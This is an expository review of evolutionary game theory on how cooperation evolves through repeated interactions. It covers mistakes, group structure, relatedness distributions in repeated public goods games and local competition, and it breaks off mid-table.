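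But mistakes also remove the neutrality that makes indirect invasions possible. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018) note in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* that neutral stepping stones are always available if players cannot make mistakes. With mistakes, even players who intend to cooperate with each other sometimes defect, so selection can act on how their strategies respond to defection.

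Tit-for-tat is still vulnerable when players make mistakes. With a 1% mistake rate, an unconditional cooperator in a tit-for-tat population earns 19.5, while tit-for-tat players earn 18.3, because the unconditional cooperator never retaliates after a mistake. Selection therefore favours unconditional cooperators until they make up about 93% of the population, far more than defectors need to invade. Without mistakes, unconditional cooperators could spread only by drift, which is slower and less reliable. A small payoff penalty for using a more complicated strategy has a similar effect. García and Traulsen describe an earlier model in which such a penalty made unconditional cooperation more successful than tit-for-tat and produced cycles.

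Other strategies benefit from mistakes. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if the partner cooperated and changes it if the partner defected. After one accidental defection, two players with this strategy both defect once and then return to cooperation. If a win-stay, lose-shift player accidentally defects against an unconditional cooperator, it keeps defecting because the partner still cooperates. With rare mistakes in an endless game and b = 3, an unconditional cooperator therefore earns only 0.5 per round in a population of win-stay, lose-shift players, who earn 2 with each other. Selection removes the unconditional cooperators before they become common enough for defectors to invade.

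However, win-stay, lose-shift is worse than tit-for-tat at starting cooperation. It cooperates with a defector every other round and loses 5.3 over the running example's ten expected rounds, compared with 1 for tit-for-tat. Without mistakes, it needs relatedness above 0.21 to invade always defect, more than four times what tit-for-tat needs. Since win-stay, lose-shift is better at preserving cooperation, an invasion condition for either strategy alone does not describe the whole process.

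Simulations suggest that this protection has limits. In *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, cooperation based on strategies like win-stay, lose-shift evolved when players moved simultaneously and the game lasted at least about ten rounds, but cooperation was unlikely to evolve in shorter games. In *Coevolution Of Finite Automata With Errors*, Ioannou (2013) found that when mistakes were more frequent, automata evolved to be simpler, less cooperative and less tolerant of defection.

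### Splitting a population into small groups

Population structure does not always help reciprocity. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (Murase, Hilbe and Baek, 2022) models 120 individuals divided into equal-sized groups. Each individual plays an endlessly repeated donation game, with rare mistakes, against every other member of its group. Players can use any of the 16 deterministic memory-one strategies. They usually imitate more successful members of their own group, occasionally imitate outsiders, and very rarely try a random strategy.

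Murase and colleagues compare a single group of 120 with 60 groups of two, keeping c = 1:

| Benefit | One group of 120 | Sixty groups of two |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Almost entirely uncooperative | More cooperative |
| 3 | Highly cooperative, mostly win-stay, lose-shift | Much less cooperative |
| 6 | Full cooperation | Full cooperation |

When the benefit is low, the small groups help tit-for-tat spread. In an endless game, the loss from one unreturned act of cooperation is negligible, so tit-for-tat and always defect earn the same when paired, and each is equally likely to take over a group of two. A group of two tit-for-tat players then earns more than a group of defectors, so outsiders tend to imitate its members. One tit-for-tat mutant therefore replaces a population of defectors with a probability of about 1/2, compared with 0.18 in a single group of 120.

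With a benefit of 3, as in the running example, small groups instead make win-stay, lose-shift vulnerable to a mutant strategy that cooperates only after both players have defected. In a mixed pair, the mutant earns 1.67 per round and its win-stay, lose-shift partner earns 0.33, so the partner tends to imitate the mutant. In a single large group, the mutant would still earn 1.67, less than the 2 that almost everyone else would earn from one another. Once the mutant has spread through the small groups, always defect can replace it.

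These groups combine assortment with intense local competition, because each player's only partner is also its main rival. This probably explains much of the contrast with van Veelen and colleagues, who find that a little assortment greatly helps cooperation.

Murase and colleagues also show that comparing two strategies can reveal little about what happens when more are possible. If payoffs affect imitation equally strongly within and between groups, dividing the population into groups changes how likely each of two strategies is to replace the other, but not which one does so more easily. With 16 strategies, these changes are enough to turn a mostly cooperative population into a mostly uncooperative one.

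### Repetition combined with competition between groups

If players can cooperate by any amount, cooperation can unravel in more ways. *Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024) simulates groups of 24 in which partners take turns transferring part of an endowment, and each transfer doubles in value. A strategy consists of an opening transfer and a rule for responding to the partner's last transfer. Each pair interacts 100 times, and either 8 or 16 members of each group migrate per generation.

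Efferson and colleagues vary how flexibly players can respond to a partner's transfer. In the simplest version, players can match the transfer, always escalate or always de-escalate, and cooperation evolves and persists under a wide range of conditions. A slightly more flexible version adds what they call ambiguous reciprocity, in which a player gives more than they received after a small transfer and less after a large one. Cooperative strategies still often invade in this version but never persist.

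The collapse begins with drift in how strongly players would escalate after a low transfer. This hardly matters when everyone opens generously and escalates, because transfers are already so high. Unconditional cooperation drifts among tit-for-tat players in much the same way. A tiny amount of drift lets ambiguous strategies invade, and strategies that de-escalate then replace them. Because ambiguous reciprocity disappears after causing the collapse, its absence in nature would not show that it is unimportant.

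The failure does not seem to occur because relatedness is too low for cooperation to start. The earlier formula for identity by descent gives r of about 0.03 in groups of 24 with 8 migrants. If each cooperative act gives the recipient twice what the actor gives up and a game lasts 100 rounds, tit-for-tat needs r of only about 0.01 to invade defectors. This comparison is rough because the formula for tit-for-tat ignores local competition and partial cooperation, but it agrees with the finding that cooperation often starts. Increasing the number of interactions to 1,000 made little or no difference. Nearly eliminating migration, which raises relatedness, increased cooperation only slightly.

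These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a little assortment is enough. The models differ in two important ways. Van Veelen and colleagues allow only full cooperation or defection in each round, and assortment in their framework does not create competition within small groups. Efferson and colleagues reduced local competition in some simulations by letting individuals migrate after playing but before competing to reproduce, and cooperation still collapsed. Partial cooperation therefore seems the more likely reason for the different results, although testing this directly would require changing one feature at a time.

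Competition between groups can prevent the collapse. In a model by Efferson and colleagues, groups competed, and the group with more resources was more likely to win. When players interacted only once, group competition supported cooperation only if few individuals migrated, winning depended very strongly on resources, and the gains from cooperation stayed in the group until the contest. When group members interacted repeatedly, cooperation evolved under many more conditions, in some cases even with 16 of 24 members migrating. Cooperation often far exceeded the sum of what repetition and group competition produced separately. Small differences between groups were enough, with only about 4% to 7% of the variation in strategies lying between them. Adding mistakes or weak selection to the model gave very similar results.

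In this combined model, players typically evolved to open generously and escalate with their own group, and to open with small transfers and de-escalate with outsiders. Efferson and colleagues tested this pattern with people from two groups in Papua New Guinea, the Ngenika and the Perepka, who played a single exchange either within their group or across groups. The 36 first movers paired with someone from their own group gave much more than the 37 paired with an outsider. Second movers tended to escalate within their group and de-escalate with outsiders.

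The experiment's results fit the combined model better than they fit either mechanism alone, but they are weaker evidence about how the behaviour evolved. People can also learn from their own society how to treat members and outsiders, and two neighbouring groups cannot show how widespread the pattern is.

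## Repeated public goods games: why average relatedness is not enough

In most of the models so far, individuals help one partner at a time, even if they live in groups. But people who hunt together, share food or defend a territory produce something that benefits the whole group, including members who did nothing. A cooperator in such a group can't withhold help from only the defectors, so it must either keep contributing or stop helping everyone.

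Average relatedness r is enough to determine whether tit-for-tat can invade in pairwise games, but not in games with larger groups. Cooperation in larger groups lasts only where enough cooperators happen to live together, and populations with the same r can differ in how often this happens.

### The repeated public goods game

In a public goods game, each member of a group of n decides whether to contribute. Contributing costs c and produces a benefit b, which the other n − 1 members share equally. If a fraction x of the other members also contribute, a contributor earns bx − c. In the running example this is 3x − 1, which is positive only if more than a third of the others contribute.

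In the repeated version, the group plays T rounds on average. Defectors never contribute. Conditional cooperators contribute in the first round and continue only if at least a fraction θ of the other members contributed in the previous round. In a group of two, this strategy is tit-for-tat.

If all the other members are either defectors or conditional cooperators, x is the fraction of conditional cooperators among them. A conditional cooperator then earns bx − c over the whole game if x is below θ, and T(bx − c) otherwise. With θ = 1/3, the running example gives:

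| Conditional cooperators among the other members | Payoff from one round | Payoff over the whole game |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 |
| 20% | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| One third | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 5 |
| All | 2 | 20 |

The payoffs at the two extremes are the same as for tit-for-tat in pairs. In between, the payoff rises slowly up to the threshold and ten times as steeply above it. It also jumps at the threshold unless θ equals c/b. If θ is 1/2, for example, a conditional cooperator earns almost 0.5 when slightly fewer than half of the others contribute and 5 when exactly half do.

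The threshold θ = c/b is a natural choice because it requires little knowledge. Conditional cooperators only have to stop when contributing leaves them worse off, which happens when x is below c/b. They don't have to recognise individuals or remember who did what.

Real animals might try more than once before giving up. Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha (2011), in *Two-level Fisher-Wright framework with selection and migration*, allow for this by dividing the number of opportunities to cooperate by the number of failures an individual tolerates. Their example is an early human who could join a group activity 50 times a year for 20 years and would give up after about ten failures, which gives T = 100.

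With θ = c/b, a conditional cooperator would always do better by defecting if the rest of its group stayed the same. When the group is below the threshold, defecting saves the cost of the first round. When the group is well above it, the others keep cooperating anyway, so defecting saves the cost of every round. Even a cooperator whose contribution is just enough to keep the others cooperating earns 0 in the running example, but it would earn 1 in the first round by defecting.

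Schonmann and colleagues therefore call this strategy strongly altruistic and contrast it with tit-for-tat in pairs, which benefits its carriers once it is common. In the running example, tit-for-tat spreads without relatedness if its share exceeds 1/18. If groups form at random, a conditional cooperator with θ = c/b does worse than defectors at every frequency, so it needs relatives throughout its spread.

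### Same relatedness, different outcomes

When conditional cooperators are rare, nearly all defectors live in groups without them and earn 0. The cooperators therefore invade exactly when their average payoff is positive.

Suppose that on average a tenth of a cooperator's fellow group members are also cooperators, so r = 0.1. In the running example with θ = 1/3, this could happen in several ways:

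| How cooperators are distributed | Average payoff, one round | Average payoff, ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Every cooperator has 10% cooperators among the others | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| A quarter of cooperators have 40%, and the rest have none | −0.7 | −0.25 |
| A tenth of cooperators have only cooperators, and the rest have none | −0.7 | 1.1 |

Conditional cooperators can invade only in the last population. In a single round the three populations are equivalent, because each additional cooperator adds the same amount to the payoff and only the average number matters. Over ten rounds, cooperators in groups below the threshold still lose at most 1, while those in groups above it gain ten times as much as in one round. Concentrating the same number of cooperators in fewer groups therefore helps them invade. The middle row shows that reaching the threshold isn't always enough, because a group barely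 above it gains little from continuing.

Such differences could easily arise in nature. Boyd and Schonmann note that variation in group size, mating system and population structure can produce different distributions of cooperators with the same average relatedness. For a project that succeeds only if enough members take part, such as raising a roof, average relatedness does not appear in their invasion condition. Rare cooperators invade if the benefit, multiplied by the probability that enough of their fellow members are also cooperators, exceeds the cost.

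### The viability condition

To find out which distribution to expect, we need a model of how groups form. Schonmann and colleagues consider a very large number of groups of n individuals who reproduce asexually. As before, an individual's fitness is 1 + δ × payoff. Each generation has three steps:

1. Groups reproduce. Each new group descends from one old group, and groups with higher average fitness are more likely to be chosen as its parent.
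2. Members compete. Each individual in the new group has a parent in the old group, and fitter members are more likely to be that parent.
3. A fraction m of all individuals leave their groups, and chance alone determines which vacant places they fill.

Within any group, defectors have more offspring than conditional cooperators. The cooperators can spread only because groups with many of them produce more new groups.

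The model leaves out relatives who migrate together and groups that choose whom to admit, both of which could raise relatedness. Its assumptions about local competition are more favorable to cooperation, because a successful group can produce several new groups instead of having its members compete for a fixed number of places.

Suppose a mutation produces a single conditional cooperator. While its descendants are rare, each group that contains some of them competes almost entirely with groups that contain none. We can therefore calculate how many groups with j cooperators a group with k cooperators produces, on average, in the next generation. That average depends on how many new groups the parent group produces, the chance that each new member has a cooperator as its parent, and the chance that cooperators migrate. A migrant cooperator almost always joins a group without other cooperators,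 so it adds a group with one cooperator.

These averages form an n × n matrix. Multiplying the current numbers of groups of each kind by this matrix gives the expected numbers one generation later. After many generations, the proportions of each kind of group stop changing, and the number of cooperators changes by the same factor every generation. This factor is the matrix's leading eigenvalue, λ, and the viability condition is λ > 1.

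λ is easy to find at the two extremes of migration. If everyone migrates, rare cooperators are always alone in their groups, so λ is 1 − δc and they die out. If nobody migrates, a group can become all cooperators and its descendant groups will stay that way, so λ is 1 + δ(b − c)T and cooperators can spread. A critical migration rate separates these two outcomes.

For example, Schonmann and colleagues calculate λ for groups of two that play a single round with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.3. Cooperators eventually increase by 7.8% per generation if 24% of individuals migrate, but decrease by 6.6% if 34% migrate. The critical migration rate is about 29%.

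Whether cooperators increase or decline at first may not predict whether they eventually spread. In another of their examples, groups of ten play 100 rounds with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.01, and cooperators continue if at least two others contribute. The critical migration rate is 16.3%. At 15.3%, cooperators who start out alone in their groups decline at first because they have no one to cooperate with. Those who start in groups of cooperators at first grow faster than their long-run rate, because migration has not yet broken up those groups. Both populations eventually reach the same distribution and the same positive growth rate. At 17.3%, both eventually decline.

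Measuring once whether cooperators are increasing therefore doesn't show whether they can invade. The viability condition compares growth rates only after the cooperators have reached their typical distribution across groups.

### Counting relatives under weak selection

For larger groups, the matrix is cumbersome and depends on the payoffs of both defectors and cooperators. Weak selection in the small-influence sense removes most of this difficulty, because one can then calculate both r and the distribution of cooperators with δ = 0.

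In a large population where cooperators are rare, two cooperators in the same group have almost certainly inherited their strategy from a recent common ancestor. The number of cooperators in a cooperator's group is therefore the number of individuals identical by descent to it, including itself. If π(k) is the probability that this number is k, and v(k) is the payoff of a cooperator in a group with k cooperators, the viability condition becomes

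π(1)v(1) + π(2)v(2) + … + π(n)v(n) > 0.

For cooperation to invade, the average payoff of a rare cooperator must be positive. The payoffs of defectors who live with cooperators no longer matter, because they could affect the result only by changing how cooperators are distributed, and this effect is negligible under weak selection.

We can find the probabilities π by following one individual's line of descent. With probability m, the individual is a migrant and has no relatives in its group. Otherwise, its mother belonged to the group's parent group. If i members of that parent group, including the mother, were identical by descent to her, each other member of the new group is a relative with probability (1 − m)i/n, because it must descend from one of those i members and must not have been replaced by a migrant. Repeating this calculation over generations leads to a stable distribution.

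In groups of three with 25% migration, for example, the result is as follows:

| Relatives among the two other members | Actual probability | Probability if each were a relative independently |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 49% |
| One | 31.0% | 42% |
| Both | 14.5% | 9% |

Average relatedness is 0.3 in both columns, but relatives are more clustered in the actual population. If one of the other members is a relative, the mother probably had several relatives in her group, so the remaining member is more likely to be a relative too.

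### The distribution in large groups

When groups are large and migration is low, r is approximately 1/(1 + 2nm), where nm is the average number of migrants per group in each generation. Schonmann and colleagues prove that the fraction x of a group identical by descent to a given member then follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 1/r − 1. This distribution has a simple formula for the probability that the fraction of relatives exceeds any given value x:

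(1 − x)^(1/r − 1).

With one migrant every two generations, average relatedness r is 1/2, and an individual's group is equally likely to contain any fraction of relatives. With fewer migrants, most individuals live mainly with relatives, while with more migrants, most have few relatives in their group but a minority have many. If r = 0.1, which corresponds to 4.5 migrants per generation, 2.6% of individuals live in groups where more than a third of the members are their relatives. Doubling r to 0.2 raises this share nearly eightfold, to 20%.

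The spread of this distribution doesn't shrink as groups get larger, provided the number of migrants per group stays the same. With r = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 0.09, almost as large as the average, whether groups have 100 members or 10,000. *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* calls this "persistence of variability", and it is why repeated cooperation can start even in large groups.

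### A closed-form condition

With the beta distribution, we can write the viability condition as a formula. A conditional cooperator's average payoff comes from the first round, which every group plays the same way, and from later rounds, in which only groups at or above the threshold cooperate.

The average payoff in the first round is br − c. For the later rounds, the natural threshold is θ = c/b, which a cooperator's group reaches with probability (1 − θ)^(1/r − 1). In the groups that reach it, the average fraction of cooperators is θ + (1 − θ)r, because the part of this beta distribution above any value has the same shape as the whole. The average payoff per round in these groups is b[θ + (1 − θ)r] − c, which equals b(1 − θ)r because bθ = c.

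Multiplying this payoff by the probability of reaching the threshold gives br(1 − θ)^(1/r). There are T − 1 later rounds on average, so cooperators invade if

br − c + (T − 1)br(1 − c/b)^(1/r) > 0.

Dividing by b and collecting the terms gives

r[1 + (T − 1)(1 − c/b)^(1/r)] > c/b.

In the running example with r = 0.2, a cooperator loses 0.4 on average in the first round. It has about a 20% chance of being in a group that continues, where it gains 0.4 in each of the nine later rounds. The later rounds therefore add about 0.71 on average, for a net gain of about 0.31. With r = 0.1, the cooperator loses 0.7 in the first round, and the later rounds add only about 0.05 because so few groups continue. The critical value of r is about 0.18.

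Solving the condition for other values gives the following thresholds, shown next to the relatedness that tit-for-tat needs in pairs:

| Expected rounds | Pairs, b/c = 3 | Large groups, b/c = 3 | Large groups, b/c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.048 | 0.176 | 0.101 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.106 | 0.060 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.072 | 0.040 |

Repetition helps much less in large groups than in pairs. A tit-for-tat player needs only one fellow carrier as its partner, which happens with probability r. A conditional cooperator in a large group needs many fellow carriers at once, and the probability of this falls very steeply as r declines. In long games, the required relatedness is therefore roughly inversely proportional to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

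The reduction can still matter in real populations. With b/c = 5 and a single round, cooperators can invade only if fewer than two migrants per generation enter each group, but with 100 rounds the limit is about eight. Schonmann and colleagues contrast such results with the common view that altruism can spread through competition between groups only if the groups exchange almost no migrants. They quote a review that puts the limit at less than one successful migrant per two populations over a population's lifetime. They attribute the common view to biologists' focus on single-round games.

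The formula also holds for other thresholds, with an extra term for the payoff at the threshold. Schonmann and colleagues find that, for any number of rounds, θ = c/b requires the least relatedness. In the running example with ten rounds, the required r is about 0.21 with θ = 0.2 and about 0.20 with θ = 0.5, compared with 0.18 with θ = 1/3.

Cooperators whose threshold is too high (θ = 0.5) give up in some groups where continuing would benefit them, but they can still invade at very low relatedness if the game is long enough. Cooperators whose threshold is too low (θ = 0.2) continue in some groups where they lose in every round. More rounds multiply these losses as well as the gains, so these cooperators need r above 1/6 however long the game lasts.

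### When the formula reduces to Hamilton's rule

If the game has one round, the second term disappears and the condition becomes r > c/b. The condition is the same if cooperators never stop contributing (θ = 0), because repetition then multiplies every payoff by T and leaves the sign of the average unchanged. It is also the same in large groups if cooperators continue only when everyone contributes (θ = 1), because groups in which everyone contributes are too rare to affect the result.

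In the one-round and unconditional cases, a cooperator's payoff is linear in the number of cooperators in its group, so the average payoff depends only on the average number of cooperators, and therefore only on r. This is true for groups of any size and doesn't require the beta distribution.

Tit-for-tat in pairs also meets this requirement, even though its payoffs are not additive in the sense of equal gains from switching. Suppose each member of a group plays a separate repeated game with every other member. In the running example, a tit-for-tat player loses 1 to each defector and earns 20 with each fellow tit-for-tat player. Replacing one of its defecting partners with a tit-for-tat player therefore always adds 21 to its payoff, however many other tit-for-tat players are in the group. The condition is r > 1/21 in groups of any size, as Schonmann and colleagues confirm for general b, c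 and T.

Average relatedness is not enough in a repeated public goods game because the value of one more cooperator depends on how many other cooperators are in the group. Neither repetition itself nor group size makes it insufficient. With separate partners, a tit-for-tat player can keep cooperating with one while refusing to help another. In a public goods game, a few defectors can benefit from everyone's contributions, and too many of them end cooperation for the whole group.

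### Why repetition seemed useless in large groups

Two widely used methods give the condition r > c/b for the repeated game in large groups, however many rounds it lasts. Both treat the distribution of relatives incorrectly, but in different ways.

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used one of these methods in 1988 to study whether reciprocity could evolve in sizable groups. They assumed that each of a rare cooperator's fellow group members was also a cooperator with probability r, independently of the others. The number of cooperators among them therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses.

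In a large group, such a distribution is very narrow. With r = 0.1, about 10% of the other members would be cooperators in almost every cooperator's group. If the threshold is 1/3, cooperation would almost never continue after the first round, so adding rounds would make no difference. If r were above 1/3, cooperation would almost always continue, but cooperators would already gain from a single round. The critical relatedness would therefore be 1/3 for any number of rounds.

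In a group of 50 with r = 0.1, the probability that at least a third of a cooperator's fellow members are also cooperators is only about three in a million under independent sampling. Under the beta distribution it is 2.6%, almost ten thousand times as high.

Whether one group member is an individual's relative is not independent of whether another is, because group members share a family history. With r = 0.1 in a large group, a randomly chosen member has a 10% chance of being the individual's relative. If that member is a relative, the chance that the next one chosen is also a relative rises to 18%. It rises to 25% after two relatives and 31% after three, because each relative is further evidence that the individual's recent ancestors left many descendants in the group.

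Schonmann and colleagues found the mistaken conclusion repeated in two textbooks, one coauthored by Boyd. Boyd has since accepted the correction. In their 2019 paper, Boyd and Schonmann explain that Boyd made the assumption to avoid modelling how groups form, and used it again in a 2010 model of punishment. They now consider it inadequate because it underestimates, "sometimes badly", how easily cooperative strategies can increase when rare.

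The other method uses calculus. Peter Taylor and Steven Frank introduced it in 1996 for traits that vary continuously, such as how much food an individual shares. It treats fitness as a function of an individual's own trait and the average trait in its group. If a mutant differs only slightly from the residents, a plane usually approximates this function well. The slopes of the plane give the marginal cost and benefit of the trait. Hamilton's rule follows, and r is the only information about the group that it requires.

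*The Taylor-Frank method cannot be applied to some biologically important, continuous fitness functions* explains why this can fail for repeated games. In its model, residents all contribute the same amount and continue as long as enough others contribute at least that much. A mutant contributes slightly more, and continues to do so only if a fraction θ of the others match its higher amount. The payoffs imply that it otherwise returns to the residents' level.

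Suppose residents contribute 1 unit and mutants 1.01 in the running example. If 20% of the other members are mutants, a mutant earns 0.004 less than a resident would in an ordinary group. If 50% are mutants, it earns 0.05 more. Making the mutation ten times smaller divides both numbers by ten, so the gain is still 12.5 times the loss, and the threshold still has an effect however small the mutation is.

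A plane can't represent these payoffs. Per unit of extra contribution, a mutant loses 1 if it is alone and gains 20 if all the others are mutants. On a plane, the payoff would rise linearly between these values, so a mutant would gain 3.2 when 20% of the others are mutants, but it actually loses 0.4. Fitness changes smoothly along each line with a fixed fraction of mutants, but the slopes along different lines don't fit together into a plane. The slopes that apply when mutants are rare in the group describe only a single round, so using them gives r > c/b for any T.

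The remedy, as before, is to find a mutant's payoff for each possible fraction of fellow mutants, then average these payoffs over the distribution of relatives. Replacing the slopes with statistical regression coefficients keeps the form of Hamilton's rule, but these coefficients also depend on the distribution.

This is compatible with the earlier finding that synergy becomes negligible when strategies change by small steps, because the mutants respond differently. In the earlier example, a slightly cooperative mutant also responded only slightly to cooperation. Here, mutants make a very small extra contribution but respond fully to whether others do the same. They are like the player who rarely cooperates first but always copies its partner, and who needs relatedness of only 1/21 to invade.

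The example therefore requires individuals to distinguish a contribution of 1.01 from one of 1. If they sometimes misjudged contributions, their chance of continuing would change gradually with the amounts given. A small enough mutation would then hardly affect that chance, and the derivative method should work. The method is more clearly wrong when a mutation turns defectors into full conditional cooperators, however small δ is.

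Some experiments with microbes suggest that the benefit of cooperating depends non-linearly on how many others cooperate. But *The Taylor-Frank method cannot be applied to some biologically important, continuous fitness functions* acknowledges that selection in these experiments may have been strong. Further experiments are needed to test whether the same pattern holds for mutations with very small effects.

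### How accurate the approximation is

The closed-form condition assumes large groups, low migration and weak selection. According to Boyd and Schonmann, the beta distribution is an adequate approximation even for groups of ten with migration rates of up to 25%. But small errors in the distribution can have a larger effect on the critical relatedness, which depends on the rare groups with many cooperators.

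Schonmann and colleagues calculated the critical relatedness under weak selection without the beta approximation, for groups of 20 with b = 5 and c = 1, where cooperators continue if at least four others contribute. The closed-form condition gives higher values:

| Expected rounds | Exact value, groups of 20 | Closed-form condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.087 | 0.101 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.060 |
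| 500 | 0.024 | 0.045 |

In this case, cooperators can invade at lower relatedness than the approximation predicts. Part of the reason is that the approximation assumes low migration, but a relatedness of 0.04 in a group of 20 means that about a third of the members migrate each generation. For groups of 100 and 100 rounds, the exact threshold is 0.055, much closer to the approximation's 0.060.

Strong selection causes a different problem because it makes the distribution of cooperators depend on the payoffs. The effect can be slight in small groups. For the pairs that play one round with δ = 0.3, the critical migration rate of 29% corresponds to a relatedness of 0.339, measured by neutral genetic markers (those that don't affect fitness), instead of 0.333. For tit-for-tat in the running example, the same matrix method gives a relatedness of 0.051 with δ = 0.1, compared with 0.048 under weak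 selection, even though two tit-for-tat players then have three times the fitness of two defectors. Cooperation becomes slightly harder to start because defectors more often replace the cooperators they are paired with.

In larger groups, stronger selection can instead make invasion easier. Schonmann and colleagues find that the critical migration rate often increases substantially when δ is large, though it doesn't always rise steadily with δ. This is probably because successful groups can multiply before migration breaks them up when selection is strong, so cooperators live with other cooperators more often than expected from neutral markers.

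For groups of 50 with b = 3 and c = 1, *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* reports excellent agreement between the weak-selection condition and the full calculation when δ is small. Longer games require a smaller δ, because payoffs grow with the number of rounds. With δ = 0.001, a group of conditional cooperators in the running example has a fitness of 1.02 after ten rounds and 3 after 1,000 rounds, compared with 1 for a group of defectors. The product δT is therefore a better guide than δ alone to whether selection is weak, and the weak-selection formula is least certain to apply in long games, where repetition helps most.

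## How many rounds a group needs: thresholds, punishment and crowding

The formula for conditional cooperators in large groups applies only when every contribution adds the same amount to the payoff. Schonmann and Boyd derived a rougher rule for the number of rounds that rare conditional cooperators need to invade. It works for many payoff functions, including those of projects that either succeed or fail.

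### The rule

As before, conditional cooperators contribute in the first round and continue only if at least a fraction θ of the group contributes. In a single round, a cooperator gets a negative payoff, v0, when hardly anyone else contributes. Its payoff when exactly a fraction θ of the group contributes, vθ, must be positive.

Under the beta distribution, a rare cooperator lives in a group that reaches the threshold with probability (1 − θ)^λ, where λ = 1/r − 1. If relatedness is low, λ is large and this probability falls steeply as θ rises. Most groups below the threshold therefore contain very few cooperators, and most groups above it are only just above it. Schonmann and Boyd treat every group below the threshold as if its cooperators earned v0 once, and every group above it as if they earned vθ in each of T rounds. The average payoff is then positive if

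[1 − (1 − θ)^λ]v0 + T(1 − θ)^λ vθ > 0,

and solving for T gives

T > (−v0/vθ) × [(1 − θ)^(−λ) − 1].

The first factor depends on the game and measures the loss from a failed attempt relative to the gain from a successful round. The bracket depends only on relatedness and the threshold, and equals the odds against living in a group that reaches the threshold.

In the running example with θ = 1/2, v0 is −1 and vθ is 0.5, so the first factor is 2. If r = 0.1, the odds are 511 to 1 and the game must last more than 1,022 rounds. Averaging over the whole beta distribution gives only about 550 rounds, because cooperators in groups below the threshold lose about 0.70 on average instead of 1, and those in groups above it earn 0.65 per round instead of 0.5. The rule is less accurate when vθ is close to zero. With θ = c/b, vθ is zero and the rule wrongly implies that no number of rounds is enough. The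 rule works best for projects with a clear jump in payoff at the threshold.

The bracket varies enormously over realistic values of relatedness:

| Relatedness | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.2 | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 174 | 56,000 | 560 trillion |
| 0.04 | 12 | 211 | 17 million |
| 0.07 | 3 | 18 | 10,000 |
| 0.10 | 1.6 | 6.5 | 511 |

For low thresholds, the bracket is close to e^(θλ) − 1, so it grows exponentially with 1/r. Halving relatedness from 0.04 to 0.02 roughly doubles the rounds that tit-for-tat needs in pairs, but it multiplies the bracket by 15 when θ = 0.1 and by more than 250 when θ = 0.2. A small error in a field estimate of relatedness can therefore change the prediction greatly.

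### How well the rule predicts simulations

Schonmann and Boyd simulated 100,000 groups with δ = 0.001, starting with one cooperator per thousand individuals. A cooperator lost 0.5 in a round below the threshold and gained 0.7 in a round at or above it, when defectors gained 1. They estimated the number of rounds at which cooperators and defectors had equal fitness. These are some of the results:

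| Typical group size | Threshold | Relatedness | Predicted rounds | Observed rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20% | 0.116 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 80 | 20% | 0.062 | 19.8 | 22.9 |
| 120 | 15% | 0.044 | 39.9 | 48.2 |
| 200 | 10% | 0.027 | 31.1 | 42.7 |

Some of these runs included local competition, and the predictions allow for it.

Schonmann and Boyd attribute much of the error to drift, which is strong when a type is rare. In the last row, the population had about 20,000 cooperators among 20 million individuals. The beta distribution implies that only about 450 of these cooperators lived in groups that reached the threshold, and that there were only about 20 such groups. Chance events in a few families could therefore noticeably change the average fitness of cooperators.

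Drift probably doesn't explain all of the error, because it should produce errors in both directions, and cooperators needed more rounds than predicted in eight of the nine cases where invasion was possible. But the rule was never wrong by more than about 40%, which is small compared with the effect of a slight change in relatedness.

### Relatives as competitors

Limited migration makes neighbours more closely related, but it also makes them compete with each other. In *Altruism in viscous populations*, Taylor (1992) asked which effect is stronger when individuals play a single round. A population is viscous if offspring tend to stay near their birthplace. In the asexual version of his model, each group has n breeding females. A helper gives up c offspring to provide b extra offspring, shared among the whole group including the helper. A fraction s of the offspring stay in the group and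 the rest disperse. The offspring then compete for the n breeding places in each group.

Suppose that n = 10 and s = 0.9, with b = 3 and c = 1. A female's average relatedness to the offspring born in her group, including her own, is about 0.37. The three extra offspring add 1.11 to the helper's inclusive fitness, slightly more than the 1 she loses by having one fewer offspring herself. But of the two offspring that helping adds overall, an average of 1.8 stay and compete, displacing 1.8 others. Nine tenths of those displaced were born in the same group, and losing them reduces the helper's inclusive fitness by 0.60. The total effect is 1.11 − 1 − 0.60 = −0.49, so selection opposes helping.

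If fewer offspring disperse, relatedness rises, but so does the number of relatives displaced. Taylor shows that the two changes cancel exactly, so relatedness has no effect on whether helping spreads. For any dispersal rate, helping spreads only if b/n > c, so the helper's own share of the benefit must exceed the cost. The same is true in the sexual versions of the model.

The cancellation depends on when individuals help. If each female has k offspring that help one another just before dispersing, the condition is still b/n > c, but kn individuals share the benefit. A helper's own share needs to exceed only c/k, so altruism can evolve. Helping at this stage is more effective because many beneficiaries leave and compete elsewhere.

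Taylor's result is compatible with Hamilton's rule. According to *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994), the rule still gives the correct condition if one measures relatedness relative to an individual's local competitors.

### When successful groups can grow

Taylor's groups have a fixed size. In the model that Schonmann and Boyd use for local competition, groups can grow, but their members have fewer surviving offspring when the group is above its normal size. The strength of local regulation, L, measures this effect: if a group is 1% too large, its members' fitness falls by about L%. A crowding factor Q then measures how much of the benefit of cooperation is lost. When the migration rate m is low,

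Q ≈ −1/(1 + 2m/L).

Q lies between −1 and 0. It has this effect because cooperators usually had cooperative ancestors in the same group, whose help made the group larger, and the crowding lowers the fitness of its present members. If local regulation is weak compared with migration, successful groups mainly send out more emigrants and Q is close to 0. If local regulation is strong, they stay crowded and Q is close to −1. Limits on the size of the whole population don't affect Q, because they affect every group equally.

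In a public goods game with one round, cooperators now spread if

r[b + Q(b − c)] > c.

Crowding therefore takes away a fraction −Q of the net gain from cooperation, b − c. With 5% migration, the running example requires the following relatedness:

| Strength of local regulation | Q | Required relatedness |
|---|---|---|
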